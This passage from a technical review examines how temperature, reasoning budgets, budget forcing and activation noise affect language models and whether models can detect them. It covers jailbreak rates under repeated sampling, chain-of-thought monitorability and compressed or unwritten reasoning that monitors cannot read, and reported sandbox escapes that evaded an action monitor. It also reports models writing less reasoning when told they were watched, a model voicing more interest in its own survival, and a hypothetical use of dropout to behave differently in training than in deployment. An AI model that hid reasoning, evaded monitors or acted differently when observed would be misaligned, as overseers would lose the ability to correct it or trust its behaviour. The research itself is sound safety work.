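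Higher temperatures made the outcome less consistent. Depending on the model, 5 to 12 per cent of requests received more than one label across the five seeds at T = 0, and 13 to 24 per cent did at T = 1.0. Greedy decoding at T = 0 should have given identical answers, but small numerical differences in parallel computation can change which token has the highest probability. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6 per cent of requests at T = 0. Some of the inconsistency also came from the labelling model, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers.

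Consistency depended heavily on the type of request. Across all the settings, answers to requests for copyrighted text were the least consistent. Of those requests, 89 per cent fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Temperature presumably has the most influence where training did not settle how the model responds.

Answers were less consistent at higher temperatures, but full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0 per cent of answers. Larsen warns that this may reflect less coherent answers rather than better refusals. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found the opposite trend in a test that used an adversarial prompt, with harmful output rising from 2 per cent at T = 0 to 20 per cent at T = 1.

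Part of the disagreement may come from how many answers researchers collect. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test with plain harmful requests and no special prompting. It measured the share of requests for which at least one answer was harmful, after a single answer and after many. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Temperature | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
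|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

The higher temperatures look slightly safer than greedy decoding when each request gets one answer, but T = 1.0 is clearly worse than T = 0.7 when each gets a thousand. An example with two requests shows how both can be true. Suppose that the choice to refuse or comply depends on a single token, and that at T = 1 a model refuses the first request 99 per cent of the time and complies with the second 99 per cent of the time. The average rate of compliance for one answer across the two requests is then 50 per cent at every temperature, because the changes in the two rates cancel out. But the chance that the first request gets at least one compliant answer in a hundred is 63 per cent at T = 1 and 1 per cent at T = 0.5.

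A low temperature therefore protects best where the model already refuses reliably and someone can repeat a request many times. If an operator could tell which requests the model tends to comply with, they could raise the temperature for those, but blocking them would be simpler.

Other studies support the point about repeated answers, though less precisely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests at T = 0.8, its software's default. On an informal reading, about 42 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. A cruder measure, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase, gave 100 per cent. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) adds that a single answer becomes a less reliable guide as safety training improves and harmful output becomes rarer.

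Low temperature makes a model easier to test. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the most common label among the five seeds 98.7 per cent of the time at T = 0, but only 90.3 per cent at T = 1.0. This helps only if users get the same temperature as the testers. A developer who tests at T = 0 and then releases the model at T = 1.0 has measured its most likely answer to each request but learned little about the other answers it could give.

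If an operator lowered the temperature to 0.3 to keep refusals steady, a model could in theory undo the change by flattening its logits. It couldn't do so by rescaling them at T = 0. But decoding at T = 0, known as greedy decoding, also makes the model repeat its mistakes, and it produced the highest rate of harmful first answers in the test of Llama 3.1 8B. All these measurements come from small open models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

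## Limits on reasoning

A model can learn about its sampling temperature only from the tokens it has already written. A limit on its reasoning may be far easier to detect, because some providers state the limit in the text the model reads. It may also be impossible to detect, if the software stops generation after a fixed number of tokens. People use the term "reasoning budget" for both kinds of limit, and also for effort levels, which developers train a model to follow.

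### Cut-offs, announced budgets and effort levels

To enforce a cut-off, the serving software only has to count tokens. In Anthropic's API, the max_tokens parameter sets the maximum number of tokens in a single response, and generation stops at that limit, even mid-sentence. The model never receives this number, and it can't detect the cut within that response because no forward pass follows it.

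Operators can also cut off only the reasoning. Reasoning models write their reasoning between an opening marker and a closing marker. Once the reasoning reaches a set limit, the software can add the closing marker itself, and the model then writes its answer. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a gradual version. Near 95 per cent of the limit, the software starts raising the logits of the closing marker and of a line break, which makes the model more likely to finish on its own. At the limit, the software inserts both.

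After a cut like this, later forward passes process the shortened reasoning, so the model could in principle notice that the reasoning breaks off. The open models that Napa and colleagues tested did little better than chance at detecting such cuts.

An announced budget relies on the model to limit itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains how a customer can give Claude a token budget for a whole agentic task, in which the model repeatedly calls tools, such as a command line, and reads the results. Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the text. In one example, the budget is 100,000 tokens. Claude uses 5,000 on its thinking and a first command, leaving 95,000. The command returns 2,800 tokens of output and Claude uses another 4,000, leaving 88,200.

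The token budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. Claude may also overreact to a tight budget. If a customer allows only the minimum of 20,000 tokens for a programming task that would take hours, Claude may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early. A researcher counting refusals under a tight budget could mistake these responses for caution about the content of the request.

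The countdown can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that if customers resend the whole conversation and also subtract the tokens already used, the countdown will fall too fast and Claude will wrap up earlier than necessary. An announced budget influences the model through the text it reads, so an incorrect number can affect its behavior as much as a correct one.

An effort level, such as low, medium or high, adjusts how much a model reasons without giving it a token count. Anthropic describes effort as controlling how deeply Claude reasons at each step, while a task budget covers the total amount of work. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the level is a short line in the system prompt (the instructions at the start of the input). OpenAI trained the models to write more or less reasoning depending on that line.

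Providers of closed models don't always publish how they implement reasoning effort levels. But unless the software switches to other weights or intervenes in the generation loop, the effort level has to enter the forward pass in some form. A model that follows the level in this way must therefore be able to detect it.

Besides the advisory budget, Anthropic offers an enforced cap on spending. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates it with an agent that researched a market on the web under a $0.10 cap. The platform totals the cost of the tokens at list prices and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. It checks only between requests to the model, so this session stopped at $0.12, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written any of its report. When Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

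The spending cap covers every thread in a session, including any subagents the main agent starts. The max_tokens ceiling applies to each request separately, so it does not limit an agent's total work. An agent that makes 50 requests under a ceiling of 10,000 tokens could still write 500,000 tokens.

| Limit | What stops the work | What the model has to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one response | The software | Nothing |
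| Forced end of reasoning | The software | The closing marker, at the cut |
| Spending cap | The platform | Nothing |
| Task budget | The model | A running countdown |
| Effort level | The model | An instruction or other input |

### Budget forcing

The best-known method of controlling reasoning length from outside the model is what Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call budget forcing. In *s1*, they applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. To shorten the reasoning, the software adds the closing marker early. To lengthen it, the software blocks the closing marker and adds the word "Wait" instead.

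In one example, a model counts the letter r in "raspberry", arrives at 2 and tries to stop. The software adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy without forcing | Accuracy with forcing | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |
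| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |

The seven-point gain on AIME amounts to two questions and levelled off by the sixth forced continuation. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the closing marker too often can trap a model in repetitive loops. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried up to eight forced continuations on smaller models and varied the inserted wording to avoid such loops. One model held up better than the others at two, four and six continuations but dipped at eight, while another got worse throughout.

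*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested shortening and lengthening the output separately and concluded that nearly all of the relation between length and accuracy came from shortening. Two Qwen models that normally write brief solutions began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they had needed. The s1 model could still answer correctly with only a third of its original output. Wu's explanation is that models trained on long reasoning often reach the answer early and then check it or solve the problem again. This makes s1 partly insensitive to a cut-off even though it does not adjust its reasoning in response.

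Lengthening did little. Wu added "Wait" twice to the AIME answers of four other models and recorded how often the final answer stayed the same:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the second "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
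| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7 per cent of the time after the second "Wait". Answers that did change sometimes changed back. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model gave the wrong answer, corrected itself after the first "Wait" and returned to the wrong answer after the second. A minimum amount of reasoning is therefore much harder to enforce than a maximum, because software can stop a model from writing more but can't make the extra tokens useful.

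Adding "Wait" is also hard to classify as either a global setting or a content intervention. The software adds the word whatever the text is about, but unlike a plain cut-off, the word suggests that something may be wrong.

Wu also found that adding a hint to the end of a response didn't make the other models stop reasoning, so Wu used the system prompt to tell them to answer immediately. Most complied, but r1-distill-Qwen-32B kept reasoning and had to be left out of the shortening experiment. A model can ignore a limit that it has to carry out itself, whether or not it has detected the limit in any meaningful sense.

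### Ways to make up for a limit

Suppose a problem takes W steps of working, and a model writes each step in k tokens. The operator allows L tokens of reasoning. The model may also do some working inside its answer, using A tokens, and may do U steps without writing them down. In a rough sketch, it can solve the problem if

$$\frac{L + A}{k} + U \ge W$$

If a problem takes 100 steps at 20 tokens each, a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens leaves room for only 50 steps. The model could still complete all 100 by writing each step in 10 tokens, by using another 1,000 tokens in the answer, or by doing 50 of the steps without writing them down. Real steps aren't interchangeable in this way, but the example shows why limiting reasoning tokens alone may not limit what a model can do.

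Denser writing is the easiest to observe. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, told models to keep each step of their working to five words at most, and included examples of such drafts in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the results were:

| Instruction | GPT-4o accuracy | Tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 53.3% | 1 | 64.6% | 1 |
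| Write short drafts | 91.1% | 44 | 91.4% | 40 |
| Reason in full | 95.4% | 205 | 95.8% | 190 |

GPT-4o kept roughly 90 per cent of the accuracy it gained from full reasoning while using about a fifth of the tokens. These are older models and easy problems, and the short drafts worked less well without the examples. Still, a 50-token limit would have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only about four points, even though it looks severe next to the usual 205.

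The s1 experiments contain a less deliberate case. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing, which counts tokens from outside the model, with limits stated to the model, including a limit on the number of steps. When the model had fewer steps, it wrote more tokens in each, so the total changed little. Training had evidently taught it to meet the step limit without reducing its computation, which depends on tokens. Budget forcing kept the length within bounds every time.

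Shorter reasoning can also be harder for other people, or other models, to follow. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, count compression among the ways in which a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, can become less useful to a monitor. They describe extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

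$$I = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \text{reasoning})$$

H is entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the output. If a monitor rates a response as equally likely to be safe or unsafe, its uncertainty is one bit. If reading the reasoning always lets it predict the result with 90 per cent confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in all three kinds of degraded model that Bakker and Anwar tested, including the one with compressed reasoning. A loss of clarity from compression may therefore be reversible, at least in models that researchers have degraded on purpose.

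A model can also move its reasoning into the answer. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma and colleagues (2025) filled the reasoning section of a model's response with a short statement that the thinking was finished. The model then wrote out a solution in the answer section. With a limit of about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3 per cent on a set of competition problems, against 28.9 per cent when it used the reasoning section as usual. The worked solutions were short enough to finish within the limit, unlike much of the model's usual reasoning.

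A model can therefore still reason when its reasoning section is switched off, by working through the problem in its answer. This is fairly harmless for oversight, because anyone who reads the answer can also read the working. An operator can limit this by capping all output tokens, as max_tokens does, instead of only the tokens between the reasoning markers.

### Reasoning that the model never writes

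A token limit has the least effect on reasoning that a model does without writing it out. GPT-4o scored 53.3 per cent on GSM8K with one-token answers, which shows that even a 2024 model could solve many short problems in its activations alone. The network's depth limits this kind of reasoning, because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Writing down a result allows further steps, because the next pass can start from that result at the first layer.

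The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how much newer models can do without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system, and reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

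The clearest figure is for mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. No earlier model in the test could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how many steps the network performs, since a network can do in parallel what a student does in sequence.

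With no written reasoning, the hardest problems a model could solve went from 6 student-minutes to 40. That is a large change for an operator who uses a reasoning limit to restrict what a model can do, and a stricter limit can't reverse it because there is no written reasoning left to remove. In the sketch above, U has grown, and the operator controls only L and A.

Much of the growth seems to come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token of an enormous quantity of text. Developers measure the resulting base model by its perplexity on text that it hasn't seen, which is the exponential of its average surprise per token:

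$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied OpenAI's models at different stages of development. They found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the network's architecture improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. One plausible reason lower perplexity helps is that human text leaves out much of the working. A textbook may give an equation's solution immediately after the equation, and a network can predict that solution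 well only if it works it out in the forward pass.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the correlation and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish the same comparison. The post also mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its text through some of the same layers more than once. If the reports are right, part of Astra's jump could come from extra depth, because each loop allows more dependent steps before the next token. In that case the 40-minute figure wouldn't measure the effect of perplexity alone.

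The timing is consistent with pretraining playing an important role. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published perplexity scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Most of the progress in between came from training after pretraining and from models that reason in writing, which let a monitor read much of what they did. Mowshowitz cautions that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between models with different tokenisers or training data.

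GPT-6 Astra may be insensitive to a reasoning limit, or it may compensate by doing more unwritten work when the operator allows less writing. A researcher could look for compensation by comparing the model's activations on the same problem with and without a limit, although the text in the two runs would soon differ. In either case, the limit reduces the model's ability less than it appears to.

### Whether longer reasoning is safer

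An operator may reduce a model's reasoning to make it less capable of something dangerous, or increase it in the hope of better judgement. There is evidence that increasing it can help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much they reasoned. In some tests, the attacker controlled part of the prompt and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often when the models reasoned more, and the success rate often approached zero, although the researchers hadn't trained the models to withstand these attacks.

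Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped much less when the rule itself was ambiguous, as policies about harmful requests often are. More reasoning makes a model more likely to find the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but when a policy is open to interpretation, it may only produce a better argument for complying. The researchers also found that attackers could sometimes get a model to reason less, or to spend its reasoning on something unproductive.

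*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) presents several tasks on which longer reasoning makes models' answers worse. In one, models are asked how many pieces of fruit a person with an apple and an orange has, and the question includes an irrelevant probability about the fruits' varieties. The answer is two, but Claude models became more distracted by the probability as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction but tended to treat a simple question as the famous puzzle it resembled. When predicting students' grades, some models that reasoned for longer relied less on hours of study, the sensible predictor, and more on weaker predictors.

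One of their results bears directly on safety. When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks where they expected problems. The two papers are therefore compatible. Extra reasoning helps when the model can check its work against a clear standard, but it can do harm when it gives the model more opportunities to find something misleading.

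Both papers tested models from 2024 and 2025. Research from 2026 focuses more on what others can learn from the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper for ICML 2026, finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that monitors that read the reasoning do better than those that see only actions. Its score multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

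*Monitoring Monitorability* compares a large model at low effort with a smaller model at high effort. The smaller model can match the larger one in ability and be easier to monitor, because it has to write down more of its working, though it costs more to run. In the sketch's terms, this suggests that an operator who wants readable reasoning should prefer a model with a small U and give it a large L.

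Long reasoning also seems harder for a model to control. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models quickly got worse at following instructions about what their chain of thought should contain as they reasoned for longer. AISI's later tests partly support this. Ifeng reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to.

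The findings on training are harder to reconcile. In March, OpenAI found that this kind of control decreased with more training after the base model, but in November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase it. Both may be right about different kinds of training, since the earlier result came at least partly from open-weight models and the later study concerned OpenAI's own development process. The later result is more relevant to the models people now use. Wang and colleagues expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve, although they call their two measures imperfect.

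Monitoring can become considerably less effective if an operator shortens a model's reasoning so much that the monitor can judge only its actions. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, researchers told models to escape while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to Ifeng, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

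AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. This gives operators a reason to limit written reasoning. If a harmful task needs more reasoning steps than a model can do without writing them down, a strict limit may prevent the task, and under a looser limit the model at least has to write its reasoning where a monitor can read it. But a strict limit protects less as models get better at unwritten reasoning, and it is just as likely to prevent harmless tasks that need as many steps.

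An operator can lose readable reasoning even without setting a limit. Ifeng also reports an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Any text in the input may change how long a model reasons, so a developer who measures reasoning under one system prompt can't assume the same length under another.

For a model already in use, allowing more written reasoning is usually safer, provided that a monitor reads it. A developer can check this by running the same tasks at several reasoning limits and recording the model's success rate and the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches. If a lower limit cuts the monitor's catch rate but leaves the success rate almost unchanged, it has removed evidence about the model's behaviour while barely reducing the model's ability.

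## Random noise in activations and weights

Random noise directly changes the network's activations or weights, unlike temperature or a reasoning limit. Because noise has no topic, it is a good test of the idea that models can't recognise a change that has no content.

### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to make up for the loss. With a dropout rate of p, each activation x becomes

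$$x' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ x/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

Developers use dropout during training, so that a network doesn't come to rely on any single component, and switch it off when they deploy the model. Gaussian noise instead adds a small random number to each activation:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The random numbers average zero, and the standard deviation σ determines their typical size.

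Suppose four activations are 4, −2, 0.1 and 1. Dropout at p = 0.5 might keep the first and last and double them, which gives 8, 0, 0 and 2. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 might give 4.3, −3.1, 0.7 and 0.8. Both methods return the original values on average. Dropout changes each activation in proportion to its size, with a standard deviation of |x|√(p/(1−p)), so it barely affects the 0.1. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation for every activation, and here it made the 0.1 seven times as large.

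Unlike a steering vector, which pushes the activations the same way every time (toward "London", for example), noise pushes them in a new direction with each draw, without consistently favouring any idea. It can still detectably change their length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If 5,120 activations have a length of 10, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to each increases the length to about 12.3, because the squared length rises from 100 to about 151. Later layers could in principle use a change like this without any information about which random numbers caused it.

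### Finding the disturbed sentence

In April 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, tested whether models do use such traces. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* reports their experiments on eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They put two copies of a sentence in the prompt, labelled A and B, perturbed the activations of only one copy, at every token and in every layer, and asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. The copies were worded identically, so the text couldn't give the answer away.

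Without a disturbance, most models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. With enough dropout or noise, all eight reached about 80 per cent or more, and most reached 100 per cent. Most models still reached 90 per cent when the sentence was only three tokens long. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them.

A model might pick out the disturbed sentence without recognising the disturbance, if noise drew it toward that sentence whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues showed models two sentences on different topics, disturbed one, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50 per cent. Every model scored above 95 per cent until the disturbance became strong enough to damage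 its comprehension.

For each model, this gave a range of strengths that starts where the disturbance begins to affect the model's choice of sentence and ends where easy questions begin to suffer:

| Model | Dropout rate p | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14 to 0.68 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
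| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 to 0.52 | 0.009 to 0.04 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36 to 0.86 | 0.14 to 0.27 |

The noise levels differ so much between models presumably because their activations differ in scale. In every model, the noise became noticeable before it did visible damage. An operator would therefore struggle to add noise that makes a model get easy questions wrong but goes unnoticed. More delicate behaviours might change at lower noise levels.

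The researchers also checked whether the models were simply choosing the sentence they assigned a lower probability. For most models, the disturbance if anything raised the probability of the copy it was applied to. The researchers speculate that models track how far their activations stray from their usual patterns, but leave the mechanism open.

### Yes or no

A second test was harder because the models had one sentence to judge instead of two to choose between. They read the sentence and answered yes or no to whether there had been a perturbation. When there had been none, no model said yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest perturbation in each model's range, most models said yes at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and at least 95.9 per cent for Gaussian noise.

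Noise could also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues applied noise to the sentence and asked unrelated questions. When the right answer was no, as with "Is that sentence written in French?" about an English sentence, every model answered yes at most 17.1 per cent of the time. They also asked questions with no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The answers varied between models, but a general tendency to answer yes couldn't explain the results of the main test.

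Llama3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did worse than the others at the yes-or-no test, although all three could pick out the disturbed sentence when they had two to compare. Olmo rarely said yes. Its developers have published its weights from every stage of training, so the researchers could trace this to preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. That training had made Olmo more likely to say no whenever a question had no clear answer, including the one about the coin, but hadn't made it less sensitive to the disturbance.

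Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two things. If H is the share of disturbed cases in which a model says yes and F is the share of undisturbed ones, its sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A model that says yes to 84 per cent of disturbed sentences and 16 per cent of clean ones has a d′ of about 2. So does a much more cautious model that says yes to 16 per cent of disturbed sentences and 0.14 per cent of clean ones. Anyone who looked only at how often the second model said yes would conclude that it hardly noticed the noise.

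This may partly explain a contrary result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which found that none of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could tell whether their computation had been altered. The main measure was the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered run than to an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, it was 0.5007. But one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable run, so its result would be exactly 0.5 even if its network had registered the alterations. Its confidence in that answer did differ between altered and unaltered runs, with a score of 0.647.

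Ferrara also mainly altered activations at a single layer, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed either every layer or at least a third of them. Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weaker models on the LawZero yes-or-no test. Ferrara's results therefore show limits on what smaller models can report about a narrow change, but they don't contradict the finding that models can locate a broad one.

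Ferrara also found that the models' activations contained information about the change even when the models didn't report it. A simple classifier trained on the activations detected the change with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75 per cent in Mistral 7B. After extra training on 800 examples, Qwen correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones in a new test. Fairly little training might give a model the ability to report such a change, whether a developer intends this or the training has some other purpose.

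### Where the ability comes from

The base version of Olmo3.1-32B, before any chat or safety training, located the disturbed sentence more often than chance. Every later version exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. During the first stage of pretraining, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run and rose only toward the end, well after the model had learned to answer easy questions about the sentences.

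Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested a related model, OLMo 3 32B, and measured the trace left in its activations separately from what the model reported. Each prompt contained nine sentences, so a random guess at which one had been altered would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. They added the same vector to the activations at every token of one sentence. The vector pointed either in a random direction or toward a concept, and was four times as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. They then compared the model's answer with the prediction of a simple classifier applied to its activations.

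| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even when the network's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time. In another experiment with random networks, the trace was still readable 256 tokens after the last sentence. So the architecture itself carries information about the disturbance forward, and pretraining gradually teaches the model to use that information in its answers.

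The finished model's accuracy dropped from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. A model that fails to report one disturbance may therefore report a very similar one. Rubin and colleagues also added the same vector to every token in the sentence, so their vectors were much less like ordinary noise than those in the LawZero experiments.

### Naming the disturbance

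Fornasiere and colleagues also asked models which disturbance they had received, dropout or noise. Most models did a little better than chance overall, but often became less accurate as the disturbance grew stronger. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as either disturbance grew stronger.

Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout", which it gave in 95.8 per cent of cases with the weakest dropout and 99.0 per cent with the strongest. It correctly answered "noise" in only 4.4 per cent of cases with the weakest noise and 14.5 per cent with the strongest. This rise suggests that stronger disturbances did not simply increase its preference for "dropout". With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", between which it had no strong preference, it identified noise correctly in up to 86.7 per cent of cases.

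The researchers tried 50 other pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate", while still applying dropout or noise. None produced the same pattern in either Qwen model. This suggests that these models connect each disturbance with the meaning of the word, and makes it unlikely that the disturbance merely favours one of the two answer positions.

Most of the other models could learn the distinction from examples in the prompt. Three averaged more than 75 per cent with up to nine labelled pairs. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, possibly because they had to overcome an existing association. None of the models was trained with either disturbance, according to their technical reports. A simple classifier could easily tell dropout from noise in the activations, and Fornasiere and colleagues say the puzzle is how a model links that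 difference to words it has only read about.

Recognising that something is unusual is much easier than identifying the cause. Lederman and Mahowald found the same with injected concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which only the prompt pushed a model toward a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported an internal intervention anyway, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a model that answers yes in the LawZero test may have noticed something strange without recognising it as added noise. The results for the two Qwen models are harder to explain this way, because those models could tell the two disturbances apart even though both were strange.

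### Telling training from deployment

Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use dropout to tell whether it is in training. Suppose a model favours answer A but its trainers reward answer B. If it gives A during training, the algorithm changes its weights to make A less likely, but giving A after deployment leaves them unchanged. A model that could recognise dropout might learn to give B when dropout is present and A when it is absent. Its trainers could then infer little from its behaviour in training about how it would behave in use.

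Models may already get this information from the text. The researchers cite a June 2026 report in which Anthropic says its recent models can distinguish training data from deployment data. A developer can try to remove such clues by making training prompts more realistic, but this wouldn't remove a clue from dropout, which is present regardless of the prompt.

For now the worry is mostly hypothetical. Many recent language models don't use dropout, although Fornasiere and colleagues note that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 does. They didn't test whether any model behaves differently when it recognises dropout, or whether models trained with dropout recognise it more easily. Developers could avoid the problem by training without dropout, but they would lose whatever benefit it brings.

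### Recognition without a remedy

All eight models could locate dropout and Gaussian noise, neither of which has any content. This is strong evidence that models can recognise a change without content. In earlier tests, models judged their sampling temperature at chance. Temperature has no content either, so the better explanation for the difference is that noise acts inside the forward pass, while temperature is applied after it.

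The noise in these experiments affected only one sentence of the prompt, so even in the yes-or-no test, the model could compare that sentence with the clean text around it, including the question. If an operator added the same amount of noise to every token, the model would have no clean text for comparison, and the noise would also disturb the layers that produce the report. A model might still recognise global noise from what it learned about normal activations in training, but these results don't show that it would.

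The experiments also didn't test whether models can compensate for the noise. The models answered in a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning, and nobody asked them to reduce the noise's effect. Even a model that recognised the noise couldn't subtract it without knowing the random numbers.

A model that located the noise could compensate more crudely by giving less weight to the disturbed sentence and more to the clean text. It might also recover through the kind of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured after deleting single attention heads. Both methods need part of the text or network to be undisturbed, so they should help less as noise spreads.

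### A test for hidden ability

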